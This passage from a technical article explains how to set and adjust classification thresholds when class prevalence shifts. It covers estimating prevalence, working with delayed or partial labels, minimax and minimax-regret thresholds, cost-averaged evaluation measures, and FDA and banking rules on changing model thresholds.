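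The iterative method also needs the right starting prevalence. A model that was never trained on the task has no training prevalence, so the researchers used its average prediction on unshifted data. When they started from the true class shares instead, calibration became worse than with no correction for every such model on the two datasets where calibration was poorest. Starting from the true shares makes the method treat the model's bias as a change in prevalence. For example, if a model's predictions average 15% when the true prevalence is 10%, and the prevalence doesn't change, starting the method at 10% gives an estimate of 15% after the first round and higher estimates after later rounds.

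A confidence threshold chosen beforehand sometimes needs little correction after a moderate shift. On a financial dataset, the error rate among the answers that Jev was confident enough to give rose from 20.5% to 20.9%.

In the same study, a conventional text classifier needed 100 to 250 training labels to beat Jev on the hate-speech data. On a dataset with 150 kinds of customer request, it did not clearly beat Jev even with all 14,939 training examples. A team with a few hundred labels should therefore probably try recalibrating before it considers replacing the model.

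### Labels that arrive late

A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults, but old labels can still be worth using if prevalence changes gradually. If an operator's latest labels date from when prevalence was 4% and it is now 2%, setting the threshold for 4% causes an excess loss of 12 per 1,000, as calculated earlier, rather than 78. Old labels are not a reliable guide when prevalence changes suddenly, as the port scans show.

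The labels that arrive first are also a biased sample. If customers report fraud within days but the bank counts a payment as legitimate only after three months, nearly all the labels for last week's payments are frauds. One remedy is to divide the early count of confirmed cases by the share usually confirmed by then. If 12 cases have been confirmed after a month, and 60% usually are by that point, the eventual total should be about 20. This assumes that the delays haven't changed.

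### Labels only for flagged cases

In many systems, the true status of cases that aren't flagged is never known. The hospital examines the 65 patients it calls back and finds that 16 are ill. That would mean 20 ill patients in all (2%) if sensitivity is still 80%, but 40 (4%) if it has fallen to 40%, and the hospital can't tell from the callbacks alone which is true.

The worst response is to treat every unflagged case as negative. Suppose an operator in the worked example, at 2% prevalence, starts at the best threshold, 1.79, which catches 58% of positives. Counting only those, the operator estimates prevalence at 1.2% and raises the threshold to 2.07. That catches fewer positives, so the next estimate is lower and the threshold rises again. It settles near 2.27, where the system catches only 40% of positives.

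But labels for flagged cases are enough to decide whether to *raise* a threshold, because raising it changes the decision only for cases that are already flagged. At the hospital, the stricter cut-off considered at the start stops flagging 5 ill patients and 39 healthy ones. A miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the change adds 15 to the loss and removes 39, a net reduction of 24. The labels of the other 935 patients don't affect this result.

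To decide whether to lower the threshold, the operator needs labels for cases that score below it. The operator can check a random sample of these unflagged cases and weight each one by the number of cases it represents. If staff check one in five, each positive they find counts as five. Positives are rare in this group (4 among the hospital's 935 unflagged patients), so it's more efficient to check a larger share of the cases just below the threshold and give those cases smaller weights.

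### When correcting beats leaving the threshold alone

Under label shift, if the likelihood ratio rises with the score, the loss keeps falling as the threshold moves from its old position towards the best one, so moving it part of the way always helps. In the worked example at 2% prevalence, moving the threshold halfway, to 1.37, reduces the excess loss from 78 to 17. A correction increases the loss if it moves the threshold in the wrong direction or too far past the best position.

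Near the best threshold, the excess loss grows with the square of the error in the log-odds of prevalence. Correcting the threshold replaces an error equal to the whole change in log-odds with the error in estimating that change, so it reduces the loss on average if the estimate's standard error is smaller than the true change. The operator sees only the estimated change, and noise makes its square too large on average by the square of the standard error. A practical rule is therefore to correct the threshold when the estimated change in log-odds is more than about 1.4 times its standard error.

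Suppose the operator in the worked example estimates prevalence from the scores of 1,000 unlabelled cases. If the estimate falls from 10% to 2%, the log-odds change by 1.70 with a standard error of about 0.48, so the operator should correct the threshold. If it falls only to 8%, the change is 0.24 with a standard error of about 0.19, so it's better to wait. With 4,000 cases the standard error would halve, and an estimate of 8% would justify a correction.

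These standard errors treat the old score distributions as known exactly, so they are too small when the training set is small. In *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions*, Evans, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) resample both the old and the new data, retrain the classifier each time and estimate prevalence again, so that the spread of the estimates includes the uncertainty from both datasets.

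A standard error does not account for the possibility that something other than prevalence changed. In the port-scan data, an estimate from hundreds of thousands of connections would have had a very small standard error but been wrong by more than 50 percentage points. Before correcting the threshold from unlabelled scores alone, the operator should label a small random sample that includes unflagged cases. If the share of positives in the sample clearly differs from the estimate, the operator should leave the threshold where it is until there are enough new labels to refit the intercept.

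## Setting a threshold in advance when prevalence is uncertain

Some operators can't correct a threshold after prevalence changes. A manufacturer may have to set it before selling a device to hospitals with very different patients, or labels may arrive too late to help. These operators need one threshold for a range of prevalences. The right choice depends on whether they most want to avoid a high loss or a loss much higher than the best threshold for the actual prevalence would have given.

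### The minimax threshold

The *minimax* threshold makes the largest possible loss as small as it can be. At a fixed threshold, the loss is a straight line in prevalence, so its highest point is at one end. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs r, the loss per case is FPR at zero prevalence and r · FNR at 100%. Raising the threshold lowers FPR and raises FNR, so the larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal:

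$$r\,\text{FNR}(t)=\text{FPR}(t).$$

The line is then flat, so the loss is the same at every prevalence. In the worked example with two bell curves and a cost ratio of 10, this happens at a threshold of 0.25, where the system misses 4% of positives and flags 40% of negatives, for a loss of 401 per 1,000.

This is also the best threshold for a prevalence of 31%, where the lowest achievable loss is highest, so an operator who uses it is acting as if prevalence were 31%. If the true prevalence is 2%, the loss is 401, compared with 200 from flagging nobody and 119 from the best threshold. At any prevalence below about 4%, the operator would do better by flagging nobody than by using the model at this threshold.

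Costs that no decision can change also affect the minimax threshold. Suppose each positive case adds 5 to the loss whether or not the system catches it, because treatment is expensive. This doesn't change the best threshold at any known prevalence. But 100% prevalence is now the worst case at every threshold, and the loss there is lowest when the system flags everybody.

*Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) shows the same problem in data from an insurance company that wants to advertise to likely buyers. Contacting a buyer gains 17 and contacting anybody else costs 1. The worst case is that nobody wants to buy, so the minimax classifier contacts almost nobody. It can lose at most 0.02 per customer, but if customers do want to buy, it can fall short of the best possible result by up to 16.32 per customer.

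### Limiting the excess loss

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues recommend minimizing the largest *regret* instead, where regret is the excess loss over the best rule for the true prevalence. If prevalence could be anything from 0% to 100% and correct decisions incur no loss, this method gives the minimax threshold again, because the lowest achievable loss is zero at both extremes. The two methods give different thresholds once the operator can rule out some prevalences.

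Suppose prevalence will stay between a and b. The fixed threshold's loss is a straight line above a concave curve, so the gap between them is largest at a or at b. Between the best thresholds for a and b, raising the threshold shrinks the gap at a and widens it at b. The larger gap is therefore smallest when the two are equal:

$$L(t,a)-L^*(a)=L(t,b)-L^*(b).$$

The slope of the line is r · FNR − FPR, so the condition becomes

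$$r\,\text{FNR}(t)-\text{FPR}(t)=\frac{L^*(b)-L^*(a)}{b-a}.$$

In other words, the line has to be parallel to the chord that joins the two ends of the best-loss curve. For a range of 2% to 10% in the worked example, the right side is (0.301 − 0.119)/0.08, or about 2.27, and the threshold is 1.28. The table gives the excess loss per 1,000 cases for this threshold and three others:

| Threshold | How the operator chose it | 2% prevalence | 5% | 10% | 30% |
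|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Minimax, any prevalence | 282 | 188 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Best at 10% | 78 | 23 | 0 | 158 |
| 1.28 | Smallest largest excess, 2% to 10% | 26 | 0 | 26 | 379 |
| 1.79 | Best at 2% | 0 | 31 | 151 | 880 |

Within the range, the threshold of 1.28 adds at most 26 per 1,000, compared with 78 for the threshold tuned at 10% and 151 for the one tuned at 2%. Plain minimax restricted to the same range does not keep the added loss this low. Even with the best threshold for each prevalence, the loss is highest at 10%, so minimax gives the threshold that is best there, 0.95, regardless of the loss at 2%.

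The limit of 26 on excess loss is guaranteed only if the true prevalence falls within the assumed range. At 30% prevalence, the threshold of 1.28 gives a total loss of 780, which is worse than the 700 from flagging everybody. A wider range is more likely to include the true prevalence, but its guarantee is weaker. For a range of 1% to 30%, the threshold is 0.88 and the largest excess loss rises to 128.

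The calculation is easier if the operator can assign probabilities to the possible prevalences. The loss at a fixed threshold is linear in prevalence, so the expected loss equals the loss at the mean prevalence, and the best fixed threshold is the one that is best at that mean. If every prevalence from 2% to 10% is equally likely, the mean is 6% and the threshold is 1.22. Its largest excess is 33 instead of 26, and its average loss is lower by less than 1 per 1,000. The choice between these two methods therefore matters much less here than the choice of range.

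### How well the method works on real data

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues trained neural networks for the prevalence at which their criterion is met, instead of only moving a threshold. They compared an ordinary network with one that limits regret over all prevalences and one that limits it over a stated range. For the two-class data, each figure below is the largest excess loss per case within that range. The costs differ between datasets.

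| Data | Assumed range for one class | Ordinary | Regret limited, all prevalences | Regret limited, stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 5% to 45% | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Insurance customers | 3% to 85% | 2.33 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| German credit | 25% to 60% | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Munich credit | 25% to 80% | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Australian credit | 25% to 80% | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

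On the last two datasets, preparing for every possible prevalence was worse than not preparing at all. The ordinary network for Australian credit was already close to the best possible throughout the plausible range, and the second version gave up that performance to protect against prevalences outside the range. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues calculated the excess from each network's error rates within each class, so the results assume pure label shift and don't show what would happen if the cases within each class also changed.

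If a model gives only a few distinct scores, there may be no threshold that makes the two losses equal. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest choosing at random between two rules for each case. For the hospital's yes-or-no flags, with a cost ratio of 3, the minimax policy would be to call back everyone flagged and about 35% of the other patients, chosen at random. *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* develops such a randomized method, which can be added to an existing neural network. Randomizing lowers the worst-case loss, but a hospital would struggle to explain to two patients with identical results why it called back only one of them.

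### Evaluating a model over many conditions

A team that has to choose a model before it knows the costs or the prevalence can average performance over many conditions. Two common measures already do this. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Suppose a false alarm costs 2c and a miss costs 2(1 − c), so that the best threshold on calibrated probabilities is c. A positive case with a score of s is missed whenever c is above s, and a negative case with that score causes a false alarm whenever c is below s. If all values of c from 0 to 1 are equally likely, their average costs are

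$$\int_s^1 2(1-c)\,dc=(1-s)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^s 2c\,dc=s^2,$$

which are exactly the squared errors.

The Brier score measures average loss over a range of costs, assuming that the operator moves the threshold whenever the costs change. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that if the threshold stays fixed, the average loss over the same costs is the ordinary error rate at that threshold. A good Brier score therefore doesn't show that the loss will be low for an operator who can't move the threshold.

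*Log loss*, which penalizes a positive case by −ln s and a negative one by −ln(1 − s), averages over costs differently, giving equal weight to equal steps in the log-odds of c. Cost ratios from 10,000 to 100,000 therefore count as much as those from 1 to 10.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) responds to a 2017 objection by Assel and colleagues that such averages include thresholds no clinician would accept. For example, doctors deciding on a lymph node biopsy might consider thresholds between 5% and 20%. The Brier score gives that range only 15% of its weight and gives half to thresholds above 50%, which imply that a false alarm is worse than a miss.

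Their solution is to average only over a plausible range, from a to b. Any score below a counts as a, and any score above b counts as b, because differences outside the range can't affect a decision inside it. Writing $\tilde s$ and $\tilde y$ for the score and outcome after this adjustment, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Big(E\big[(y-\tilde s)^2\big]-E\big[(y-\tilde y)^2\big]\Big).$$

The range of thresholds considered can change which model looks best. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk for decisions about tamoxifen, a preventive drug. Guidelines recommend it above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, trained with a focus on the 2% threshold, had a worse Brier score than the other three (0.0415 compared with 0.0263), but its loss between 1.66% and 3% was 18% lower. All four models ranked patients poorly, with AUCs of about 0.6, and the comparison assumes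 that prevalence stays the same.

In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues fix the cost ratio and average over prevalence, weighting its log-odds evenly between a lower and an upper limit. If the limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000, whereas weighting prevalence itself evenly would put only about 9% there.

Their measure corrects the model's probabilities for each prevalence before applying the threshold, so it describes an operator who always knows the current prevalence. In the worked example, that operator's loss is 205 per 1,000 when averaged this way over prevalences from 2% to 10%. With a fixed threshold, the average is 237 at 0.95 and 214 at 1.28. A well-chosen fixed threshold therefore removes most of the avoidable loss in this case, but an evaluation that assumes perfect correction would still understate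 the loss under a fixed threshold.

Averaging over prevalences can also make comparisons between groups of patients fairer. Flores and colleagues found that predictions of death in intensive care had a higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients. At equal prevalences, however, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients, and their predicted probabilities were badly calibrated. The public sample was too small to show whether this holds in the full data.

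### Reasons to keep a threshold fixed

The most obvious argument for a fixed threshold is consistency. People with the same score get the same decision this year and next, and nobody receives a fraud alert or a refusal only because other people's behaviour changed. The same concern led Sarlin and von Schweinitz to prefer crisis-warning thresholds set from policymakers' preferences. But the same score can correspond to a different risk from one year to the next, as it did at the hospital. Applying a fixed cut-off to up-to-date probabilities gives people at equal risk the same decision, which is usually the more important kind of consistency.

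A fixed threshold is also easier to audit. An auditor can check any past decision from the score alone, while a changing threshold requires a record of which value applied on each date and why. Keeping that record takes little work. A harder problem is that people who can move a threshold may do it for bad reasons. A compliance team with too many alerts can clear its backlog by raising the threshold, and the frauds it then misses may never be discovered.

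If prevalence has changed only slightly, re-tuning the threshold on a limited sample can do more harm than leaving it in place, so noise is a good reason to ignore small changes but not large ones.

Legal certainty matters most for products whose makers have promised a specific level of performance. In the worked example, the threshold tuned at 10% prevalence detects 85% of positives, while the best threshold at 2% detects only 58%. If the maker switched to the second threshold, a customer who bought the system for its 85% sensitivity could reasonably say it was no longer the same product.

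Most of these benefits come from having a fixed rule, and such a rule can let the threshold change. An operator could publish the cost ratio, take prevalence from a named registry every January, ignore changes too small to distinguish from noise, and keep the threshold within stated limits. Anyone could then work out what the threshold should have been on a given date. The operator would still need labelled cases to check that only prevalence had changed.

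### Rules for medical devices

American rules for medical AI allow this kind of arrangement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices before manufacturers can sell them, generally requires a new submission for a modification that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A threshold change that lowered sensitivity from 85% to 58% would very likely meet that test.

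The alternative is a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews along with the device. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

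The first final version of FDA's guidance, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each with a test and a standard it must meet. The plan should say whether software or people will make the changes, how often, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at some sites. For local changes, it should state the conditions that justify them. A manufacturer could therefore propose separate thresholds for hospitals with different prevalences, with a formula for setting them, upper and lower limits, and a minimum sensitivity on new labelled cases.

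The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorized plan can have legal consequences. A manufacturer that makes a significant change the plan doesn't cover, or skips the agreed tests, will probably need a new submission first. The FDA says departures from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. A manufacturer that expects prevalence to vary should therefore include threshold changes in the plan from the start.

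### Rules for transaction monitoring

American banks have much more freedom to move the thresholds in their money-laundering checks. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdraws the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

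The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice as comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring for changes in customers and markets, and considering adjustment or recalibration when performance differs meaningfully from expectations. It also recommends adequate documentation, and review by people independent enough to challenge the model's developers. It sets no timetable for reviewing thresholds and doesn't ask banks to get approval before changing them.

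The agencies say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models but not simple fixed rules, so it would normally apply to a system that scores transactions but might not apply to a rule that flags every transfer above a set amount. State and foreign regulators may have stricter requirements.

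Many banks buy these systems from outside suppliers, who may not reveal how the scores work. Under the guidance, the bank should still monitor whether the product remains accurate, and document, justify and evaluate any adjustments made to suit its own business. Comparing losses at the old and new thresholds on recent labelled cases would provide much of the justification for changing a threshold.
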